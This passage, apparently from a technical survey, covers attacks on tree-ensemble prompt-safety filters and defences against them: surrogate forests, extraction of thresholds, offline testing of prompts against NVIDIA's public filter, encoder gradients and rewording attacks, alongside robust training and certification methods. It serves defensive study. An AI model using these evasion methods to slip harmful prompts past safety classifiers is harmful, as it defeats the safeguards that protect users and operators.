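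The attacker can also build a surrogate forest and run LT-Attack or the exact solver on it. The smallest change that evades the surrogate may transfer badly to the real filter, because it only just crosses one of the surrogate's thresholds and the real filter's threshold may be slightly further away. In Papernot and colleagues' tests, evading inputs transferred less reliably between trees trained on separate sets of images than between logistic regression models, where the rate was above 94 per cent. Aiming well past the threshold makes transfer more likely, but this requires a larger change.

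### Extracting the trees

Some attackers go further and try to reconstruct the trees. In the basic method, the attacker varies one feature while holding the others fixed and watches the score. The score can change only at a threshold, so each jump reveals one. The attacker can then locate that threshold as precisely as they like, again by bisection.

This works best on a single tree, where the score often differs from leaf to leaf and so identifies the leaf an input reached. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) to copy decision trees hosted by BigML. One tree took 1,150 queries and another 4,013.

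Ensembles are harder to copy than single trees because the score is a sum over many trees, so a jump in the score doesn't reveal which tree caused it. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes a method that copies tree ensembles exactly, but it requires a service that answers each query with a nearby input that would receive a different decision. Some lenders might offer this to explain a refusal, but the operator of a safety filter has no reason to.

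Without such help, copying a large forest like NVIDIA's could take 28 million queries, since it has up to 1.4 million tests and locating each threshold takes about 20 queries. An attacker wouldn't need a complete copy, because only the thresholds near a prompt matter for getting that prompt through. But someone who can send only text can't vary one number of the embedding while holding the others fixed. The more realistic approach is to embed many prompts, record the filter's answers, and train a surrogate on them.

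### When the weights are public

An attacker needs none of this against an unmodified copy of NVIDIA's filter, because the forest and the encoder are public. Any embedding that evades the downloaded forest will also evade an identical deployed one, provided that some text produces the embedding and the operator uses the same blocking threshold.

A public model also makes the number of queries an attack needs almost irrelevant. An attacker can send as many prompts as they like to their own copy, where no operator can see the prompts or close the attacker's account. At the speed *Reflex-Guard* measured for its small encoder, 30,000 prompts would take about 18 minutes. The attacker could then send the real filter one prompt they already know will pass.

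An operator can reduce the attacker's advantage by retraining the forest on private data. The public forest then becomes only a surrogate, and attacks planned on it may fail. But the new forest would probably resemble the old one if the operator kept the same encoder and many of the same prompts. Ordinary retraining also doesn't move evading inputs further from the original ones, so an attacker who later obtained the new forest could find them just as easily.

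## Training trees to resist evasion

Ordinary training, as noted earlier, ignores how close a threshold lies to the training examples. Robust training scores the model on what each example could become after the worst change an attacker can make within a set limit ε. Andriushchenko and Hein write the goal as

minimise, over all models, the sum over training examples of (the largest loss that any change of size up to ε can cause),

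where the loss measures how wrong the model's score is. If training succeeds, evading inputs lie further from the originals, even for an attacker who holds the trees.

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, which is NP-complete for tree ensembles. A training algorithm would have to solve it for every example each time it considers a new split, so each method substitutes an easier problem. Researchers judge the results by the evasion distance or by the robust error, which is the share of test inputs that the model already gets wrong or would get wrong after some change of size at most ε.

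### Adding evading examples

One way to train trees to resist evasion is to attack the model during training and add the altered examples to the training data, as Kantchelian and colleagues did in adversarial boosting. Before growing each tree, they altered all their training images of 2s and 6s to make the current model's score as wrong as possible, changing at most 28 of an image's 784 pixels. They then trained that tree on the original and altered images, all with correct labels. Across 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images.

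The exact solver would have been far too slow for this, so they used a greedy search that changes one pixel at a time, always choosing the one that changes the score most. To find that pixel, the search follows every branch in every tree that could be reached by changing a single pixel, visiting each node at most once.

The hardened model misclassified 0.20 per cent of test images, compared with 0.25 per cent for the ordinary boosted model, although its trees had to be six tests deep instead of four. It was harder to evade than any other model in the comparison under L0, but significantly easier to evade than the ordinary boosted model under L1, L2 and L-infinity.

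The losses are more certain than the gain under L0 because the solver could not finish on the hardened model. Kantchelian and colleagues instead reported the closest evading images it found within an hour. The true minimum distances may be smaller than those reported but not larger, so the losses could be worse and the gain could be smaller.

The choice of attack probably explains part of this result. The altered images had large changes to a few pixels, so training did not penalise the model for being sensitive to small changes in many pixels. Chen and colleagues, in their work on robust decision trees, suggest that boosting also contributes because it leaves earlier trees unchanged. Evading images from later rounds affect only the later trees, and the fragile first trees stay in the final model. Neural networks avoid this problem because training on a new evading example adjusts the whole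 network.

Training on examples from a better-matched attack does help. Andriushchenko and Hein also trained boosted trees on evading examples, but used their cube attack, which changes each pixel by up to 0.3 (an L-infinity limit). Robust error at that limit fell from 89.6 to 15.1 per cent on the task of telling 2s from 6s. But many of the model's thresholds were still close to 0 or 1, where most pixel values lie.

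### Choosing each test for the worst case

Chen and colleagues instead changed how the training algorithm chooses thresholds. For a test of feature j against a threshold η, they define the ambiguity set as the examples whose value of that feature is between η − ε and η + ε. These are the only examples an attacker can move across the threshold. The robust score of the test is the lowest score the attacker can produce by moving any of them, and the algorithm picks the test with the highest robust score.

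They illustrate this with ten points in a plane. A horizontal split classifies eight of them correctly, so ordinary training would choose it. But all ten points lie within ε of the line, and an attacker who moves them all can reduce the accuracy from 0.8 to 0. A vertical split classifies only seven correctly, but its accuracy stays at 0.7 whatever the attacker does, so robust splitting chooses it.

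Computing the robust score exactly is too slow, because an ambiguity set of m examples has 2ᵐ possible arrangements and the algorithm would have to search them for every feature and threshold. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four arrangements and use the worst score: all examples stay put, all go left, all go right, or all switch sides. This takes little extra time, and they had to change only the scoring step in XGBoost, a popular boosting library. But the attacker may have a worse arrangement than these four, so the method doesn't guarantee any level of robustness.

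### Minimising a provable bound

To get such a guarantee, Andriushchenko and Hein started with boosted ensembles whose trees contain one test each. As described earlier, the lowest score an attacker can reach against these ensembles under L-infinity can be computed quickly and exactly. The training algorithm can therefore compute the exact worst-case loss for any proposed new tree and add the tree that minimizes it.

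For deeper trees, they minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, derived from the per-tree bound described earlier. The loss for an example is e⁻ᵐ, where the margin m is the model's score, taken as positive if the classification is right and negative if it is wrong. Suppose an example has a margin of 2, but the bound allows an attacker to bring it down to −1. In ordinary training, its loss is e⁻², or about 0.14, so it has little influence on the next tree. Robust training uses the lower margin, which gives a loss of e¹, or about 2.72, about 20 times as much. After growing each tree, the algorithm prunes it to make sure the bound on the total loss has gone down.

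They compared this method with the two earlier ones on boosted trees up to four tests deep. The table gives the robust error in per cent, with the ordinary test error in brackets:

| Task and L-infinity limit | Ordinary training | Evading examples added | Robust splitting | Provable boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 against 6 (0.3) | 89.6 (0.4) | 15.1 (2.3) | 6.9 (0.5) | 3.8 (0.7) |
| Sandals against trainers (0.1) | 99.8 (1.7) | 14.1 (5.5) | 13.2 (3.1) | 8.0 (3.6) |
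| Breast cancer diagnosis (0.3) | 81.0 (0.7) | 27.0 (0.0) | 13.1 (0.7) | 6.6 (0.7) |
| Diabetes diagnosis (0.05) | 55.2 (22.7) | 46.8 (26.6) | 40.3 (22.1) | 35.7 (27.3) |
| cod-rna (genetic data) (0.025) | 37.6 (3.4) | 24.8 (10.9) | 24.2 (10.2) | 21.3 (6.9) |
| Road signs, 100 limit against roadworks (0.031) | 6.0 (0.9) | 8.4 (1.0) | 9.7 (1.5) | 4.7 (2.6) |

Provable boosting had the lowest robust error on all six tasks and the study's two other tasks. The other two methods usually improved robustness too, but on the last task in the table both made the model less robust than ordinary training. For ensembles of one-test trees, minimising the bound worked about as well as minimising the exact loss and was about four times as fast.

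In the provably trained model for 2s and 6s, training placed almost all the thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. More than 80 per cent of MNIST pixels are completely black or completely white, and a change of 0.3 can't push such a pixel past a threshold in that range.

On harder tasks with ten classes, the results were mixed:

| Dataset | L-infinity limit | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
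| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 14.2% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 8/255 | 58.5% | 74.7% |

At the time, these robust errors were competitive with those of neural networks trained to have provable guarantees. The best such network in the comparison had a robust error of 8.05 per cent on MNIST and 67.96 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the trees did better than either listed network on Fashion-MNIST. But the trees misclassified 58.5 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, too many to be useful, however well they resist attack. Individual pixels are poor features for recognising objects in photographs. A filter gets better features from its encoder, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence of how accurate a robust filter could be.

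### TREANT and GROOT

The methods so far assume that every example can move by the same amount in either direction. TREANT (Calzavara et al., 2020) lets the defender describe the attacker in more detail. The defender writes rules for which features the attacker can change and by how much, gives each change a weight, and limits the total weight. TREANT then works out every possible attack in advance and uses a numerical solver to find the test with the lowest loss under attack. It also limits later tests so that a deeper tree does not become less robust. Training is slow because the number of possible attacks grows exponentially with the number of rules.

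*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduced a faster method called GROOT. Like Chen and colleagues' method, GROOT scores each test by its worst case, but it uses a formula for the attacker's best rearrangement of the examples near the threshold, so the scoring time doesn't depend on how many there are. The defender can set a separate limit on how far each feature can move in each direction, and can specify that only malicious examples move, which suits a safety filter.

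For example, suppose that 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts reach a point where the algorithm must choose between two tests. Test A sends 9 harmless prompts and 1 harmful one to the left and the rest to the right, which gives an average Gini impurity of 0.18. Test B sends 8 harmless and 2 harmful prompts to the left, which gives 0.32. Ordinary training would choose test A. But suppose 4 of the harmful prompts that test A sends to the right lie within ε of its threshold, while no harmful prompt lies that close to test B's. An attacker can move those 4 to the left, which raises test A's impurity to 0.40, so GROOT chooses test B.

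The attacker's ideal is to give both sides the same mix of prompts, which makes the test useless. If L₀ and R₀ are the harmless prompts on the left and right, L₁ and R₁ are the harmful prompts that must stay on each side, and I₁ is the number that can cross, then the ideal number of movable prompts to have on the left is

x = (L₀(R₁ + I₁) − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀).

For test A this is (9 × 9 − 1 × 1) / 10 = 8. Only 4 prompts can cross, so the attacker moves all 4. GROOT also considers more thresholds than ordinary training, including those at the limit of how far an example can be moved.

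Vos and Verwer tested single trees, each at most four tests deep, on 14 small datasets with an L-infinity limit of 0.1. In this test every example could move, harmless or not. The averages of their results are:

| Training method | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% |
| Chen and colleagues' four-case method | 74.9% |
| TREANT | 76.6% |
| GROOT | 76.9% |

GROOT trained in seconds, about a hundred times as fast as TREANT. On a set of 4,601 emails with 57 features, its accuracy under attack was 87.4 per cent, compared with 34.0 per cent for the ordinary spam classifier.

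Accuracy under attack can be misleading, because a model that gives every input the same label, such as a filter that blocks every prompt, is impossible to evade. On data from climate simulations, TREANT had the highest accuracy under attack, at 91.5 per cent. But 494 of the 540 simulations belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would score the same.

### How close these methods come to the best possible tree

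GROOT and TREANT choose one test at a time, which may not produce the best tree overall. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2022) instead used a solver to find the tree with the fewest errors, counting an example as an error if it can reach any leaf with the wrong label. This turns the contest between trainer and attacker into a single minimisation, which they wrote both as a MILP and as a logical satisfiability problem.

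The solver proved that it had found the best tree two tests deep on each of six datasets. Such a tree has at most three tests, so the method is far from handling a forest like NVIDIA's. The result is mainly useful for judging the faster methods, which came close to the best possible scores. Their remaining errors on these small problems are therefore mostly due to the limits of shallow trees or to the data.

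Vos and Verwer also show how to calculate how many errors under attack are due to the data. If two examples with different labels are so close that an attacker can move both to the same point, no classifier can be robust on both. The defender lists all such pairs and selects as many as possible without using any example twice. The number of selected pairs is the fewest errors any model could make under attack. This calculation requires no training, so a defender can use it to check whether a proposed limit is realistic.

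### How much further away the evading inputs are

Zhang and colleagues measured exact L-infinity distances for boosted trees trained with robust splitting, as well as for the ordinary boosted trees discussed earlier. They measured the robust models twice, once with as many inputs as for the ordinary models and once in a separate experiment that generally used more. The models came from Chen and colleagues' public collection.

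| Dataset | Ordinary | Robust, same number of inputs | Robust, separate experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.222 | 0.415 | 0.401 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.056 | 0.121 | 0.112 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.065 | 0.317 | 0.313 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 0.014 | 0.278 | 0.270 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Forest cover type | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
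| ijcnn1 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The distance for the ten-digit MNIST model grew about twentyfold, from about 4 brightness levels to about 70. For web spam it grew about seventeenfold, to 0.014, which is still a small change. On HIGGS it roughly doubled.

The ijcnn1 model appears to have become less robust in the separate experiment, where its distance was 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the ordinary model. The apparent drop is probably due to the inputs used. With equal numbers of inputs, the distance rose to 0.036, and Chen and colleagues also found a rise, from 0.031 to 0.037.

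Training a model against changes up to a given size does not guarantee that evading it will require a larger change. Chen and colleagues trained their HIGGS model against changes of up to 0.05, yet a black-box attack needed an average change of only 0.022, and the exact minimum distance in Zhang and colleagues' tests was smaller still. The training algorithm picks the least bad option for each split, and on some data every useful threshold has many examples close to it.

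Training against L-infinity changes also helped under L1 and L2. For images of 2s and 6s, Chen and colleagues found that the average L2 distance rose from 0.182 to 0.781 and the average L1 distance from 0.721 to 1.843. Some improvement is expected, because a change with an L1 or L2 size of 0.3 can't alter any pixel by more than 0.3. This reasoning doesn't apply to L0, where an attacker may change a single pixel from black to white.

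Robust splitting works for random forests as well. Chen and colleagues tested it on three datasets, using exact distances:

| Dataset | Ordinary forest: distance | Robust forest: distance | Ordinary forest: accuracy | Robust forest: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.244 | 0.396 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.072 | 0.154 | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.121 | 0.341 | 98.3% | 98.6% |

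Robust training hinders attackers most when they have the trees. For the ten-digit MNIST model, it raised the average change needed by HopSkipJump, which works without the trees, from 0.117 to 0.389, or about threefold. The exact minimum change, which an attacker with the trees can compute, rose about twentyfold. After robust training, HopSkipJump's average change was only 1.4 times that minimum. The benefit would matter most for a filter whose trees are public, such as NVIDIA's.

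Chen and colleagues tried limiting the depth of ordinary trees on MNIST, but even the shallowest models were much less robust than those trained with robust splitting.

### Where accuracy was lost

Robust training cost nothing on some datasets and a lot on others. Chen and colleagues report these accuracies for boosted trees with robust splitting:

| Dataset | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 98.0% | 98.0% |
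| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| Web spam | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| ijcnn1 | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Forest cover type | 87.7% | 84.7% |
| HIGGS | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| cod-rna | 96.5% | 88.0% |

The diabetes test set has only 154 people, so the gain there is just two more correct predictions. The cod-rna model's error rate more than tripled, from 3.5 to 12.0 per cent. The web spam model lost less than a percentage point of accuracy, but its error rate doubled, from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. If false positives also doubled, NVIDIA's filter, which blocked harmless prompts at a rate of 9,200 per million on its own test set, would block about 18,400 per million.

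Adding more trees can recover some of the accuracy, but it sometimes makes the model less robust. When Chen and colleagues increased the robust model from 20 trees to 200 on the forest cover data, its accuracy rose from 77.5 to 89.4 per cent, but the change that a black-box attack needed fell from 0.125 to 0.073. The ordinary model with 200 trees was more accurate, at 93.0 per cent, but the attack needed a change of only 0.055.

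Raising ε generally lowers accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein saw this consistently with provable boosting, apart from a slight gain on the shoe images. The defender therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection. GROOT has a setting for this, which specifies the share of movable examples near a threshold that the attacker is assumed to move. A defender who expects few attacks can set it lower and give up less accuracy.

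### A comparison of training methods from 2025

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compares eight kinds of tree ensemble on six datasets, with at most 10,000 examples from each. The researchers tuned every model for both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. They chose a separate L-infinity limit on the attacker for each dataset, aiming to make an ordinary forest lose about a tenth of its correct answers.

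The differences were largest on data about fraudulent online payments, where the limit was only 0.00015:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Forest with GROOT | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Forest with robust splitting | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees with robust splitting | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
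| Provable boosting, one-test trees | 78% | 78% | 47 min |

The ordinary forest lost far more than a tenth of its correct answers, and the study doesn't explain why. Small differences in a forest's settings may matter a lot on this dataset. The robust models also faced only tiny changes, so their high scores don't mean they would resist a determined attacker.

On malware-infection data, GROOT raised accuracy under attack to 58 per cent, from 41 per cent for an ordinary forest, without reducing accuracy when there was no attack. On census data, the ordinary forest was already almost as accurate under attack as without one, so there was little to gain. On some datasets, tuning an ordinary forest for both robustness and accuracy worked about as well as training trees specially to resist attacks.

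Robust splitting was less reliable for boosted trees than for forests, and the researchers say they don't know why. They consider forests with GROOT or robust splitting the most efficient choice overall. On a dataset of 351 radar signals, TREANT took 48 minutes to train, while GROOT took half a second. TREANT couldn't finish training on the three largest datasets within the 48-hour limit.

Forests trained with GROOT or robust splitting were fast to train, but measuring their robustness took 10 to 100 times as long as training them, and a developer who tunes the settings has to repeat the measurement for each candidate. Boosted trees were usually quicker to check, often by a factor of about ten. The best methods in this comparison all date from 2019 or 2020. The study does not include the newer large-spread ensembles described earlier.

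### Applying robust training to embeddings

None of these studies trained a robust ensemble on text embeddings. They used images, medical records, physics measurements, financial records and similar tables. Their closest data to prompts were web spam and email spam.

Such an experiment should be computationally feasible. Andriushchenko and Hein trained provably robust trees on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 784 features. NVIDIA's forest was trained on fewer than a quarter as many examples, with about as many features, and GROOT is much faster than provable boosting.

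Results on embeddings could easily be worse than on MNIST, though. Robust training worked so well on MNIST because most pixels are black or white, which leaves a wide gap for thresholds. Embedding values usually vary continuously, often with most of them near the middle of the range, so a useful threshold is likely to have many prompts close to it. In this respect embeddings are more like the HIGGS data, where robust splitting roughly doubled the evasion distance but lowered accuracy by five percentage points. An encoder may also spread the evidence that a prompt is harmful over hundreds of features that each separate the classes only slightly, and an attacker with an L-infinity limit can change all of them at once.

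In a filter, much of the downside of this training would probably be false positives. To stop harmful prompts from moving into a region that the filter passes, training has to extend the blocked region by up to ε around them, which also blocks any harmless prompts there. Before training, a developer could estimate how many false positives this would add by counting the harmless prompts whose embeddings are within ε of a harmful prompt's embedding in every feature. If only harmful prompts can move, any classifier that passes such a harmless prompt also lets its harmful neighbour evade it.

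The developer would also have to choose ε relative to how much each feature varies, since limits suited to pixels don't suit embeddings. Even then, the developer couldn't tell from ε alone which rewordings of a prompt it covers.

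## Why a small change to an embedding is not a small change to a text

The attacks, certificates and training methods described so far assume an attacker who can set each feature separately. Someone writing a prompt can only choose the words, and the encoder then computes all 768 numbers at once.

### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attacks in the feature space from attacks in the problem space. The feature space contains the vectors that a classifier receives, and the problem space contains the real objects those vectors represent, such as programs, PDF files or texts. A feature mapping turns each object into its vector. For a prompt filter, that mapping is the encoder.

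An attacker who has found an evading vector still needs a text with that embedding, and there may be none, because most vectors are not the embedding of any text. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an object can evade a classifier only if an evading vector exists. A proof that a region contains no such vector therefore also rules out evasion by any text whose embedding lies in that region. They also prove that if an evading vector exists and the attacker can change any feature by any amount, a successful attack is guaranteed. Attackers can roughly do this with pixels but not with embeddings, because a rewording meant to lower one feature also shifts the rest, and these side effects can raise or lower the score.

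Real attacks also have to satisfy four kinds of constraint, which are fairly loose for prompts:

- **Available changes.** A malware author may be able to add code but not remove any. A prompt's author can add, delete or replace anything.
- **Preserved meaning.** The altered prompt must still get the harmful answer from the language model. It doesn't have to mean exactly what the original meant.
- **Plausibility.** An altered program may have to look normal to an analyst. Often no person reads a prompt before the model answers it.
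- **Preprocessing.** The change has to survive any other checks, such as NVIDIA's perplexity rules, which block some garbled text.

### Evading vectors that no text produces

A tree-based filter has some protection that its evasion distance doesn't measure, because an attacker has to change the text rather than the embedding itself. LT-Attack typically returns a vector that lies just past a few thresholds and matches the original embedding in every other coordinate, and there is no reason to expect that any text has exactly that embedding. If the encoder scales its embeddings to length 1, the altered vector usually won't have length 1.

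Zaro measured a similar problem in network-intrusion data, where some features are calculated from others. For instance, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered record in the test set satisfied eight such formulas, but on average 74 to 93 per cent of the altered records violated each one. Zaro then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step, and they were almost as effective. Under the largest changes, one neural network detected 20.7 per cent of the consistent attack records, compared with 18.7 per cent of the inconsistent ones. Even a consistent record might not correspond to any real sequence of network packets.

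An attacker can use any text whose embedding falls in the region that the filter passes, without having to reproduce a particular evading vector. The boxes of a tree ensemble can be wide in features that few trees test. Pierazzi and colleagues showed that an attacker can find inputs that evade a detector even when the mapping from inputs to features has no gradient and no inverse. They copied pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones until a malware detector classified them as harmless, which took a few minutes per app on average. The attack also worked on a version of the detector hardened against evasion. Both detectors were linear models, so the experiment doesn't measure the robustness of trees, but it shows that the lack of an inverse mapping is weak protection.

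### How far a rewording moves an embedding

The gap also helps attackers, because a rewording that keeps a prompt's meaning can move its embedding a long way. Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For two embeddings u and v of length 1, it determines the L2 distance:

‖u − v‖ = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity).

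If the unit-length embeddings of a text and its rewording have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the L2 distance between them is √0.04, or 0.2. Spread evenly over 768 features, that is 0.2/√768, or about 0.007 per feature, which is a fifth of the typical feature size of about 0.036.

The same change probably alters all 768 features, so its L0 distance is 768. A certificate against changes to three or even 100 features would not apply. If the individual changes follow a bell curve, the largest is about 0.024, so a certificate for L-infinity changes of up to 0.01 would not apply either.

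A change of this kind would move a prompt across many of a forest's thresholds. If each feature's values follow a bell curve centred on the threshold that a tree tests, about 6 per cent of the tests would give a different result after the rewording. A path of ten independent tests would stay the same only about half the time, so roughly half the trees would send the prompt to a different leaf. The verdict could remain the same, because the new leaves may have similar values and the forest averages over all its trees.

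The direction of the change matters as well as its length. Suppose the filter's boundary is flat near the prompt and 0.05 away from it. A random change of length 0.2 typically moves the embedding only about 0.007 towards or away from the boundary, so it would almost never cross. A filter can therefore classify ordinary rewordings correctly even when vectors that evade it lie much closer to the prompt than those rewordings do. But attackers can try many rewordings and keep one that works, rather than choosing at random.

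These calculations are illustrations, and the similarity of 0.98 is an assumption. Published measurements vary widely:

- Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed system that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. Its encoder produces 256 numbers per text.
- *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) measured paraphrases written by a language model, all of which the researchers checked by hand.
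- *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) used language models to paraphrase mathematical statements.
- *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a single example, a long sentence about grants in which "may be available" becomes "may very well be available".

| Texts compared | Cosine similarity | L2 distance at length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, faithfully rewritten | 0.869 to 0.993 | 0.12 to 0.51 |
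| Paraphrases checked by hand | usually above 0.9 | usually below 0.45 |
| Paraphrased mathematical statements | about 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.87 |
| Grant sentence with two words added | 0.96 | 0.28 |

In most of these cases the embedding moved further than the 0.2 in the example. The figures come from different encoders and kinds of text, so they are not directly comparable, and none comes from the Snowflake encoder in NVIDIA's filter. That encoder is public, so anyone could measure how far its embeddings move by comparing those of jailbreaks with those of rewordings that still work.

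Frank and Afli (2025) provide indirect evidence in *PTEB* that the effect is common. When they paraphrased the texts in standard tests of how well encoders judge similarity, the average scores of five encoders fell by 1.7 to 5.1 points out of 100. Small encoders were not disproportionately affected.

### Opposite meanings can be closer than paraphrases

A defender cannot safely treat every text within the distance of a typical paraphrase as equivalent, because texts with very different meanings can be just as close. When Frias changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness, the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608, a distance of 0.28. Some faithful rewrites were almost twice as far from their originals. Across 56 edits that broke an instruction's meaning, similarity ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, and the system approved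 every one. In the grant example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, negating one of the two sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

Frias attributes this mostly to shared wording. Reversing an instruction may take one changed word, while restating it can change nearly every word. In 180 comparisons over nine encoder set-ups, a full restatement always moved the embedding further than a reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When both shared the same amount of wording with the original, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore reflect changes in meaning, but changes in wording can have a larger effect. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other edits that change the meaning but keep nearly the same words, such as swapping the subject and object of a sentence.

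These results concern cosine similarity, which compares two embeddings using a single number. A forest can use individual features, so it may separate texts that cosine similarity does not. The sets of texts were also small, with only 15 faithful rewrites in the test of the deployed system. Still, the results suggest that robust training may have a practical problem, because a blocked region wide enough to include faithful rewordings of a harmful prompt may also include harmless prompts that share most of the harmful prompt's words.

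### The encoder still has gradients

Only the last step of a tree-based filter lacks a useful gradient, and an attacker can study the encoder separately. The distance between a prompt's embedding and any chosen point is a smooth function of the encoder's numerical inputs, so the attacker can use its gradient to find which parts of the prompt affect the distance most. Pierazzi and colleagues note that a differentiable mapping can guide an attack this way even if it has no inverse.

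An encoder first turns each token into a vector, and the slopes describe the effect of tiny changes to those vectors. But a writer can only replace one token with another, which changes the vector much more, so the slopes may predict the effect poorly. They help guide a search but don't turn an embedding back into a text.

The encoder in NVIDIA's filter is public, so an attacker can compute its gradients exactly, without a surrogate. Galinkin and Sablotny suggest fine-tuning the encoder together with the classifier as future work to improve performance. If an operator did this privately, an attacker would know less about the features, but anyone who obtained the fine-tuned encoder could still compute its gradients.

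### Certificates for regions of embeddings

A certificate for the trees holds for every text whose embedding lies in the certified region, but it is hard to know which texts those are. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap and measured its effect on two tasks: recognising questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and recognising medical questions. Their classifier was a small neural network that received 30 numbers per sentence.

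Researchers drew a box around each sentence's embedding and used two programs to prove that the classifier gave the same answer throughout the box. ERAN uses approximate bounds and can miss a valid proof, while Marabou searches exactly. The researchers then altered the sentences with changes such as typos, reordered words and, for the medical questions, whole-sentence rewrites, and counted how many of the altered sentences had embeddings inside any box.

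| Task | Box | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | ±0.005 per feature | 88.7% | not reported | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | ±0.05 per feature | 0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Robot questions | Fitted to word changes | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Medical questions | ±0.005 per feature | 97.9% | not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical questions | ±0.05 per feature | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
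| Medical questions | Fitted to sentence rewrites | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

The small boxes were easy to certify but contained almost no altered sentences. A developer who reported only the 97.9 per cent figure would badly mislead readers about how well the classifier handles rewording.

The fitted boxes did better. To make each one, Casadio and colleagues embedded a sentence with several altered versions and drew the smallest box that contained them all. Training the network on the worst points in these boxes raised the share of boxes that Marabou could verify to 45.1 per cent for robot questions and 82.2 per cent for medical ones. A newer program, αβ-CROWN, verified 88.4 per cent of the medical boxes. More than half of the altered sentences still fell outside the boxes, even though many of the alterations used to fit the boxes came from the same methods.

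Tree ensembles would suit this approach, because adding up each tree's worst reachable leaf works even when the box has a different width in every feature. But easier proofs would not make the boxes contain more of the rewordings that matter.

A certified box can also contain embeddings of texts that should get different labels. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot user who says they like to chat to a human and asks "are you one?" A language model rephrased this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which is no longer about robots. If both embeddings lie in a certified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives them the same label, which must be wrong for one of them.

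### Certificates for changes to the text

Another option is to specify which word changes are allowed and check those directly. If an attacker may replace any of five words with one of ten alternatives, each of those words has 11 options, including the original, which makes 11⁵, or 161,051, versions of the prompt. A defender can run all of them through the encoder and the trees. If the filter blocks every one, this proves that it is robust to that set of changes. The check is exact, and it works even though the trees have no gradient.

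At the 35.3 milliseconds per prompt reported earlier for a small encoder, checking every version one at a time would take about an hour and a half. With ten replaceable words, there would be about 26 billion versions, and the check would take 29 years.

Interval bounds cover all the versions without listing them. The defender works out the range of each number entering the encoder across all allowed substitutions, then calculates the range of each number after every layer. The final ranges form a box that contains the embeddings of all the versions, and the defender can check this box against the trees. The box may be far too large, because the method ignores relationships between the numbers and the excess grows with each layer. Casadio and colleagues report that such bounds become too loose to prove anything useful in deep networks, typically those with more than ten layers. Methods based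 on zonotopes, shapes that can represent some of these relationships, give tighter bounds but take more computation.

The interval and zonotope studies that Casadio and colleagues surveyed, which date from 2019 to 2023, used networks of roughly 100,000 to a million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The smallest sentence encoder in their own experiments has 22 million. They certified only the small classifier that takes the encoder's output as input, not the encoder itself.

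Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks, and the studies that Casadio and colleagues list applied it to networks of up to about a billion parameters. For text, the defender makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, classifies them all and takes the majority verdict. If the majority is large enough, the defender can calculate a limit within which there is a statistical guarantee that no allowed change would reverse the verdict. This requires only the filter's verdicts, so it would work with trees as well as with a neural network.

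The guarantee is weaker, however. It has a chance of being wrong, which the studies set between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and it applies to the majority verdict rather than the original filter's verdict. Computing it is also slow. Most of the studies used between 5,000 and 30,050 samples per input, which would take about 3 to 18 minutes with the same small encoder. An operator could test a few hundred prompts this way before deployment, but certifying each prompt as it arrived would be impractical.

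### Free rewriting

All these methods need a precise definition of the allowed changes, such as a list of synonyms or a maximum distance between embeddings. Someone rewriting a prompt can reorder it, expand it, translate it or start again from a different premise. A certificate for word substitutions gives no guarantee about any of these changes.

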